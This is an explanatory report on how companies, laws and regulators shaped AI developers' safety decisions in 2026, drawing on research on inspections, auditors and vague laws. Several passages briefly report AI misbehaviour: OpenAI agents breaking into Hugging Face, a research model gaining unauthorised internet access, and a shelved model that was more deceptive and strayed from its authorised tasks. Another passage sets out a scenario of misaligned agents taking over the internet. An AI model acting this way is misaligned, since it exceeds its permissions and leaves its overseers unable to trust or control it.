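*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* describes two threats besides the loss of the work. The department might label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force the company to remove the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that the department's latest contract wording made almost no progress on the two limits. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that large-scale domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

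Competitors weakened its position because the department could go to them instead, as Marlow's client can go to Fernhill. According to Common Dreams, Elon Musk's xAI had already signed an agreement with the department, and Google was close to one.

Anthropic could not argue that the law prohibited it from agreeing. The department had asked for any *lawful* use, so a statute banning fully autonomous weapons or this kind of surveillance would have excluded those uses from the contract without Anthropic having to refuse them. Where the law didn't address a use or was unclear, only Anthropic's own limits applied, and the department treated them as a commercial term it could reject.

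The law protected Anthropic from some of the consequences. In late August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Lin also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with it.

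On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a different law, about the security of government purchasing. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable, rejected the claim of retaliation, and accepted Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. On this view, the limits were themselves a safety problem. A client may sincerely believe this about a developer's safeguard.

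On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

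Anthropic kept its limits and says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It could survive this because it had many other customers. Its stock-market debut in November raised $81 billion, the most on record. The same refusal would put almost a third of Marlow's annual income at risk. If Marlow wants to be able to refuse a client, finding a second one may help as much as any policy it writes.

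### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In August 2026, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It began a broader pause on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and suspended both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

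*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made. The company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

During the September pause, news emerged that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

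In 2024 OpenAI reportedly planned a launch party before it had the test results. In 2026 it cancelled a planned launch because of the test results, which is how a release condition should work. The setback was limited, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Several things could explain the difference. OpenAI had just had a serious and embarrassing incident. California's attorney general was investigating it, and the Midas Project had filed its second complaint. Some commercial pressure had also eased, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would not go public that year. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman's reason was that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. All of this happened within about three months, so nobody outside OpenAI can say which mattered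 most.

SB 53 may have contributed indirectly, because releasing the model would have required the company to publish its risk assessment, and poor results would have been unwelcome during an investigation. But the law sets no passing score for alignment tests, and Jain cited the company's own standards.

Anthropic also slowed down, with Amodei announcing on 30 November that it had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had led to the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The announcement came 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when its new shareholders might have preferred news of an early launch.

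In February the company withdrew its promise to pause, but nine months later it chose to delay training. A firm can stop without such a promise when its leaders want to, so the promise would matter when they would rather continue.

### How much external rules contributed

| Decision | Source of pressure | Promise or rule in force | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens its tests, 2024–25 | Rivals' releases | Voluntary promises to test, with no minimum time | Testing had become more efficient |
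| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Rivals that hadn't made the same promise | Its own policy, with an exception; SB 53 | Pausing alone would help less careful developers |
| Anthropic keeps its limits on military use, February 2026 | A client | Its contract | Unreliable weapons; people's rights |
| OpenAI pauses work and shelves a model, August–September 2026 | Rivals; a planned October launch | Its own standards; SB 53 | Poor control of a research model; failed alignment tests |
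| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | Rivals; new shareholders | SB 53 | A higher standard of safety |

No company in these cases said publicly that a law had determined its decision. This is unsurprising, because the laws in force mostly concern plans and reports. They may have made some bad options more embarrassing, but they didn't rule out any of them.

The selection of cases may hide some of the law's effect. If a manager at a frontier developer considers skipping a test, asks a lawyer and drops the idea, no journalist will hear about it. Public disputes come mostly from areas where the rules leave a company free to choose. Marlow's equivalent is the parental consent screen, which the client may never think to ask it to remove.

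### Why rivals asked for common rules

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. If they had asked their employers to slow down instead, any company that agreed on its own would have lost ground to the others.

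Their employers adopted similar language on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

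He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and said the other two depended on other people.

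Musk wrote an hour later that Amodei was right, Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, everyone would know the proposal was a bid for favourable regulation or an election tactic.

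His challenge is fair, and the companies partly met it with the delays of that autumn. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic will now voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for a law covering everyone. The wait Anthropic chose on its own is therefore between about a sixth and a quarter of the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too, which gives a rough measure of what a common rule might add.

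The waiting period was part of a wider proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for a law on frontier AI:

- companies assess the risks of their models
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models
- independent evaluators work inside the companies
- a speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human control
- the government can block the training or release of a very capable model until its safeguards catch up

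Other companies made their own appeals the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. The companies had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

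A US law would only partly solve the problem. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese developers would pull ahead. An American company could then tell its regulator that somebody else will do it faster, as Marlow's client tells Marlow.

Amodei also believes that firms can raise each other's standards without a law. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice for that reason alone, which would mislead the other company about what recruits value. He also objects that Anthropic races to build more powerful AI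 in order to lead on safety, and that the best practices in the industry remain far from adequate. The evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own account, and specialists have much more bargaining power at a frontier developer than they would at most firms.

### The antitrust obstacle

The companies could not agree among themselves on a slower pace without legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. Customers who win a case can recover three times their losses.

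Safety is a weak defence for agreements that restrict competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful. An agreement between AI companies to delay their models for safety reasons would risk the same ruling.

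How much risk two firms take depends on what they do together. This is a general guide for Marlow and Fernhill under US law:

| What the two firms do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to run a family trial | Low |
| They share a method for testing chatbots with children | Usually low, if they don't discuss prices, clients or launch dates |
| They agree that neither will launch before the spring | High |
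| They jointly ask the legislature to require family trials | Low, because courts generally protect joint appeals to government |
| They both obey a law that requires trials | Low, because each is following the law and has agreed nothing with the other |

The last two rows explain much of the companies' behaviour. Competitors are allowed to ask for a law together even when a private agreement with the same effect would be illegal.

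On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) over their leaders' public statements supporting an AI slowdown. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes the claim that these statements amounted to an unlawful agreement. The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, rather than just expressed similar opinions on the same day, and that this harmed them, for example through higher prices or a worse product. Both look difficult to show, particularly since much of what the leaders said was a request for government action. But even a weak case can make company lawyers reluctant to let their safety teams talk to those at rival companies.

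Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies that they may share test methods and incident reports but not launch dates. That would permit much of the useful cooperation and leave the pace of development to legislators.

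### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means an industry gains enough influence over its rules to make them serve the industry at the public's expense. Sacks made this charge against Amodei's November plan, arguing that testing and auditing are fixed costs that only large developers can absorb.

The arithmetic partly supports him. If the required tests cost $2 million a year, they would take 0.004% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 40% at a start-up with $5 million. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small firms. California and New York apply most of their duties only to firms with revenue above $500 million, for which the tests would cost less than 0.4% of revenue. Exemptions also carry a risk, since people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

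Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unregulated competition is dangerous but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that applies to every developer tends to keep the leader ahead. Berkowitz suggests another commercial motive for the proposal, avoiding a harsher crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

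The best-known research on the subject is a set of interviews with 17 AI policy experts by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. They described these channels most often:

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
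|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviews took place before the companies asked for binding limits. They record what experts believed and don't measure whether this influence changed any rule. They do suggest that the kind of regulatory capture Sacks fears is less likely. He fears rules so demanding that only the largest companies can afford to comply, while the experts mostly worried about rules that are too weak. OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 before it became law fits their concern better than his.

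The text of a proposal is better evidence of regulatory capture than its author's motives. A company trying to capture its regulator would want a federal law that cancels stricter state laws and protects any firm that complies from being sued. Amodei wrote instead that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability for the harm it causes. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agreed with him on both points. These positions could cost Anthropic a lot of money, which counts against the simplest version of the charge that it is trying to capture its regulator.

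AI companies may still set the agenda for regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed a way to measure and limit progress, and legislators who lack their own experts may end up choosing between the companies' drafts. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding research independently of the industry, and giving outside groups better access to the people who write the rules.

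A rule can both improve safety and protect large firms. Suppose the biggest maker of reading apps persuades a regulator to require trials with 2,000 families. If none of those families gets a harmful answer, the true share of families who would get one is probably below 0.15%, compared with 7% for Marlow's trial of 40. But Marlow's trial costs $375 per family, so the larger one would cost it $750,000, or three quarters of its turnover. The regulator could instead have an independent body run one large trial for several small firms and divide the cost among them. The biggest firm's reaction to that proposal would help the regulator judge why it wanted the rule.

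## Judging whether rules changed what firms do

Suppose a country requires makers of children's chatbots to run a family trial before launch. A year later, the regulator finds that 60% of them ran one and calls the law a success. Marlow, one of the firms that ran a trial, had planned it before anyone proposed the law.

### What would count as evidence

To learn what the law changed, the regulator has to estimate what these firms would have done without it. It can do this by comparing them with similar firms in a neighbouring country that has no such law:

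| | Ran a trial in the year before the law | Ran a trial in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms the law covers | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Similar firms it doesn't cover | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

Trials became more common in both countries, perhaps because of a scandal about AI toys. The best estimate of the law's own effect is therefore 10 points.

A trial protects children only if the firm acts on the results. Stronger proof would be a changed decision, such as a launch that a firm delayed because its tutor failed, or fewer children coming to harm. The table below ranks the evidence a regulator might have, from strongest to weakest:

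| Evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| A lottery decides which firms get an inspection, and an outsider measures harm | Chance, especially if there are few firms |
| Covered firms change more than similar firms that the rule doesn't cover | Some other event that affected only the covered firms |
| Covered firms change after a rule starts | Anything else that happened at the time |
| Firms with more experience of a rule behave better than others | Careful firms may also take rules more seriously |
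| Staff report that a rule influenced them | Poor memory, or a wish to look good |
| Firms publish the policies that a rule asks for | The policies may not affect any decision |

Most of the evidence on AI firms belongs in the lower half of this table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, concluded that it was too early to assess in detail how California's SB 53 and the EU's rules would affect companies' practices or the harm their models cause.

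### AI startups with ethical principles

For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI startups in early 2021, when privacy law was the main regulation that affected them. They contacted 3,790 firms, and 225 (6%) responded. Almost half of the firms had fewer than 11 employees.

The main analysis covers 160 of the startups, of which 93 (58%) had a set of ethical AI principles. Among these firms, 37 reported that their principles had led them to turn down business, 33 to stop using some of their training data, and ten to dismiss an employee. More than half reported at least one of these actions.

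Turning down a sale is a changed decision, so it is better evidence than a policy on a website. But the survey relies on founders' and executives' own judgment that their principles were the reason, and Bessen and colleagues accept that some of these actions might have happened anyway.

Startups were more likely to have principles, and to act on them, if they worked with a technology company to get data or had experience of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The table shows the difference in percentage points between startups with and without each kind of experience, after allowing for size and location:

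| | Has principles | Dropped data | Turned down business | Dismissed an employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets data through a technology company | +23 | +15 | +23 | +10 |
| Has experience of the GDPR | +24 | +18 | +8 (could be chance) | +5 (could be chance) |

A large technology company might require startups to adopt ethical principles before it shares data with them, much as app stores require consent screens. It might also prefer startups that were already careful. Surveying each firm only once can't show whether the principles or the data sharing came first.

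The link with the GDPR is even harder to interpret. Bessen and colleagues counted a startup as having GDPR experience if it had created a job, moved resources or deleted data to comply. These firms may have been more conscientious to begin with than firms that ignored the law, which the measure leaves out. A startup might also have reported the same deletion twice, once as a response to the GDPR and once as a result of its principles.

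The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. Bessen and colleagues adjusted for the age and location of the firms that replied, but they couldn't adjust for founders' interest in ethics, which probably made some of them more willing to answer.

The paper's abstract also links ethical principles to funding from institutional investors, but the tables don't support this. Startups with such investors were about 25 percentage points less likely to have principles. The only positive figure comes from an analysis that combines institutional investment with having raised money before 2020. Even there, when the estimates are added up, firms with both were about 17 points less likely to have principles than firms with neither. The abstract of the conference version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), no longer mentions the link.

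*GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2020), an earlier survey, found that startups with customers in Europe were significantly more likely to create a position or move resources from other work to handle the GDPR. Hiring someone because of a law is a real change, but the job might consist of improving products or of filling in forms. The finding also suggests that a rule can affect firms in other countries through their customers.

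Impink (2024) extended the research to 376 startups in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development*. Of these, 59% had principles. Having principles was unrelated to later venture funding, but startups that had taken steps such as dropping data or turning down business tended to raise more. Investors may reward firms that act on their principles, or successful firms may both attract investment and be better able to afford refusing a client.

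People seem to learn about the rules that apply to them. In *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, most of them in AI development. Participants in Europe were less familiar than North Americans with most ethical principles and government initiatives, though the exceptions included data protection and the EU AI Act. By contrast, the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues found Europeans more aware overall. Awareness alone doesn't establish that rules changed behavior, since a developer can know a law well and still skip a test.

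### Managers who read about regulation

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, avoided the problem of careful firms seeking out rules. They ran an online experiment with more than a thousand US managers and used random assignment to decide what each manager read. There were four kinds of information:

- a possible general law on AI
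- rules from the agency that oversees the manager's industry
- existing laws on injury, employment and civil rights
- data-privacy law, such as California's

Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* reports that all four kinds of information led managers to attach more importance to AI safety than a control group that received none. The information also reduced the number of business processes in which managers planned to use AI, which averaged 3.4. This trade-off was stronger in smaller firms.

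The managers also divided up an imaginary AI budget. Three of the four kinds of information raised the share for AI strategy by two to three percentage points, from an average of about 15%. Most of the extra money came out of the budget for staff training and buying AI products. The budget had no separate category for safety tests, so the experiment can't show whether managers would have paid for more of them.

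The managers reported only what they intended to do, and they were thinking about using AI in their businesses, not about releasing an AI product to a waiting client. The result is therefore good evidence that information about the law changes what managers think about, but weak evidence that it keeps them from skipping a safety test under commercial pressure.

Managers attached more importance to safety even when they read only about laws that already applied to them. This suggests that Marlow's safety lead could try giving the founder a one-page summary of consumer-protection law in week 1, without waiting for a new AI law.

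### Whether AI companies keep their promises

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust between 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies scored worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

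This doesn't mean that companies broke half of their promises. They had not promised to publish most of this information, and they have good reasons to keep security measures private. The weights commitment was also a poor fit for companies that develop few models of their own.

A high score doesn't show that a promise changed anything either. OpenAI scored highest for a period when its staff reportedly had about a week to test GPT-4o for severe risks. The questions covered whether a company tested its models, but a short test could count as much as a long one. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments. They also suggest that companies report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment, including which steps they would not have taken without it.

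The EU's Code of Practice appears to offer a better comparison, because some companies signed it and others didn't. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) compared how much information the two groups disclosed. The five companies in the index that hadn't signed were AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney. But signing was voluntary, and more open companies may have found it easier to sign. The index's researchers believed the Code had so far had minimal effect on transparency, because it came out midway through their work and the EU could not yet impose fines.

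For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The timing suggests the laws affected what companies wrote. However, the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions.

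Experts gave Mistral the lowest safety grade, although it is European and the EU has some of the strictest AI rules. One company's grade is weak evidence of a law's effect, and the experts were grading safety practices in general, not compliance.

### Changes to safety frameworks under SB 53

A safety framework can get longer while its existing commitments get weaker. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked individual commitments across the published versions of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The developers also added 173 new commitments.

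Zhu then checked whether readers could learn about each change from the company's own account of the revision. For 64% of the changes, the account omitted the change or mentioned only its general subject. Companies didn't clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research had mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The new version removed those figures and referred only to "historical rates". The announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

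Under SB 53, large frontier developers must justify such changes publicly. Zhu compared revisions from before and after the law took effect:

| | Before SB 53 took effect | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions with a published account | 3 | 5 |
| Significant changes not clearly identified | 60% | 67% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | 78% | 72% |

The law doesn't appear to have made changes to companies' frameworks easier to see, possibly because a company can justify a revision without listing every promise it altered. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, which would let safety staff show a manager that it would be illegal to delete a test from the framework without listing the change.

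The comparison can't show what would have happened without SB 53, since there were only eight revisions and no similar companies outside the law. It is evidence against blaming the law for companies' weaker promises, because most changes made before it took effect also weakened them.

Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first classification and repeated it as a check. The models' classifications often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or partly. The check gave stronger support to the finding that most changes weakened a commitment.

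SB 53 is also meant to give the government information about AI risks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. California could therefore learn a lot from the law before any company delays a release because of it. Lawmakers could use that information when writing the next law, but it wouldn't help an engineer trying to keep a test from being cut this month.

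### Random inspections in California

Stronger evidence comes from older industries. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* is Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress about a study of these inspections he conducted with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson.

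One study compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and evidence suggested that the improvement lasted at least five years. The study found no sign that inspections harmed employment, wages, sales or firms' survival, although the estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to about 8%.

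The researchers took their figures from insurance claims because employers' injury logs can be misleading. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and tell firms to record more. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after regulators fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Judging from the logs alone, someone might have concluded that the fines caused injuries.

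A larger trial by the same researchers, described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 workplaces in a federal inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work fell by 3% at the workplaces chosen for inspection, and by an estimated 4% at those that inspectors actually visited. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. Inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that the lottery hadn't chosen, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

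Each federal inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury prevented. Inspections therefore look worthwhile even if the smaller estimate is right. Their effect on a workplace is still small, which fits Cohn and Wardlaw's evidence that a firm's debts can matter more than an inspection.

### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

An inspection can't help much if the inspector has a reason to report good results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that may cause serious pollution have to commission an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the fee was often less than the cost of proper measurements.

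Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test another arrangement. They took 473 factories and randomly assigned half of them to a system with four changes:

- Factories had to use an auditor chosen for them at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work.
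- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, with a 20% chance of a visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

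The factories then reduced their pollution, although the legal limits hadn't changed. Pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which measures the fall relative to how much pollution varied between factories. The dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator, improved the most. Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

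### What carries over to AI

A similar conflict of interest arises when AI developers choose and pay their outside testers, because a tester who delays a launch may not get the next contract. A regulator could collect a fee from each developer, use the money to pay testers, and assign them at random. It could also repeat one test in five without warning. An industry body could do the same for Marlow's week 9 review, so that neither Marlow nor the tutoring chain chose the reviewer.

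Repeating a test would catch a tester who lied, but not a test that measured the wrong things. A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, and two competent chemists should get roughly the same result. But experts don't yet agree on which tests show that a chatbot is safe for children, let alone that a frontier model can't cause a catastrophe.

The California method would be hard to use with frontier developers because there are so few of them. If there were 12, and each had a serious incident once every ten years, together they would have about 1.2 incidents a year. A 9.4% reduction would prevent roughly one incident every nine years, which nobody could distinguish from luck.

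A randomized trial would suit small firms better than large ones. In a country with 800 chatbots for children, the regulator could inspect 400 at random. Six months later, testers who didn't know which ones had been inspected could try the same 100 conversations with all 800 and count the harmful answers. Comparing the two groups would measure the effect of inspections without relying on firms' own reports.

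The effect might not last as long as it did in California, because a chatbot may run on a different model a month after an inspection, whereas a guard that an inspector orders for a machine can stay in place for years. Inspectors would probably have to visit AI firms more often, or check whether the firms retest their products after every update.

### When vague laws help the safety team

The factories in Gujarat had to meet numerical limits, but many AI rules require "appropriate" measures. Studies of other vague laws have reached two quite different conclusions.

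US civil-rights law banned discrimination but left much of what compliance required unclear. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that many employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies as visible signs of compliance, without necessarily changing whom they hired or promoted. In later work, she found that courts came to treat these offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment, so employers had in effect helped decide what the law meant.

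The legal scholar Ari Waldman makes a similar argument about privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), where he describes companies using assessments, training and paperwork as substitutes for protecting people's data. Zhu sees something similar in AI safety frameworks, where companies are more ready to announce new measures than to announce that they have weakened a promise. This fits the theory that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do. Zhu doesn't claim that companies intend to mislead anyone, since the people who write the announcements may simply be proud of the new measures.

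Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan were more hopeful in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed chief privacy officers regarded as leaders by others in the field, and concluded that several features of US law had helped these officers gain influence. The Federal Trade Commission could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices without first listing them all, so companies needed someone who could predict what it would object to. If the law had been a checklist, managers could have given the job to a junior employee. State laws also made companies tell customers when their data had leaked, which gave senior managers a reason to listen to the privacy officer.

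Both accounts may be accurate, because the researchers spoke to different people. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed some of the most successful privacy officers in the country. Waldman interviewed engineers and others who worked on products for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), and found that the privacy officers' commitments often hadn't reached them. An officer can have influence with the chief executive while engineers continue as before. Neither set of interviews measured whether customers' data became safer.

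Marlow's own figures help show when a vague law would protect the family trial. Launching two weeks early has an expected gain of $120,000, and the most that Marlow's owners can lose is $400,000. If they care only about profit, they will keep the trial when dropping it raises the chance of losing everything by more than 30 percentage points. The chances below are invented:

| How officials apply "appropriate measures" | Chance of the penalty with a trial | Chance without a trial | Difference | Does the trial survive? |
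|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator has just penalised a similar firm that skipped its trial | 5% | 45% | 40 points | Yes |
| The regulator investigates, but accepts a written child-safety policy | 5% | 10% | 5 points | No |
| The regulator rarely investigates | 1% | 4% | 3 points | No |

The law is worded the same in every row, but it helps the safety lead only when officials examine what the firm did and penalise it for doing too little. In the second row, the cheapest way to reduce the risk is to write a policy, as Edelman's work would predict.

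Vague wording can also lead a cautious firm to do more than a precise law would require. If the law demands "appropriate measures" and the regulator is strict, nobody can be sure that a trial with 30 families is enough, so the safety lead can argue for doing more.

Who interprets the law also matters. The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied had the standing to interpret it for their whole company. If Marlow leaves this to whoever negotiates with the client, that person will probably take "appropriate" to mean whatever fits the launch date. When the developer also wrote the rule, as in the dispute over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, ambiguity tends to favour whoever has the authority to release the product.

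A regulator can keep some of the flexibility of a vague law and still give safety staff something definite to cite by publishing its reasons each time it penalises a firm or decides not to. After a few such decisions, Marlow could tell its client that a firm with a similar product had skipped its trial and been penalised.

### Checks for a board or regulator

A board doesn't need a controlled experiment to notice that its safety process never changes anything. Suppose the trial law took effect at the start of the year, and Marlow's board compares its records with those of the year before:

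| | Year before the law | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed after a failed test | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Waiver requests refused | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Planned safety hours actually worked | 55% | 85% |
| Planned product hours actually worked | 105% | 100% |
| Incidents that staff reported | 6 | 12 |
| Staged incidents that staff reported | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

A year without delayed releases could mean that the products were safe or that nobody was able to stop a launch. The board should look at what happened after each failed test. If Marlow failed three tests and still launched on time every year, the release conditions aren't working. Sometimes it isn't clear who could have stopped a launch. For example, the Future of Life Institute couldn't establish which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

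The founder granted all three waiver requests in the year before the law took effect, then refused two of four afterward. The board can read the written reasons to see whether the founder cited the law. It should also check for tests dropped from the plan without a waiver, since people may stop asking permission if they expect a refusal.

Marlow should compare hours worked with hours planned for both safety and product work. In the year before the law, safety work lost 45% of its planned hours while product work exceeded its planned hours. If both had fallen by the same amount, the likely cause would have been a general staff shortage. The board should use the plan from the start of the project, because a manager can hide a shortfall by cutting the planned hours before the comparison.

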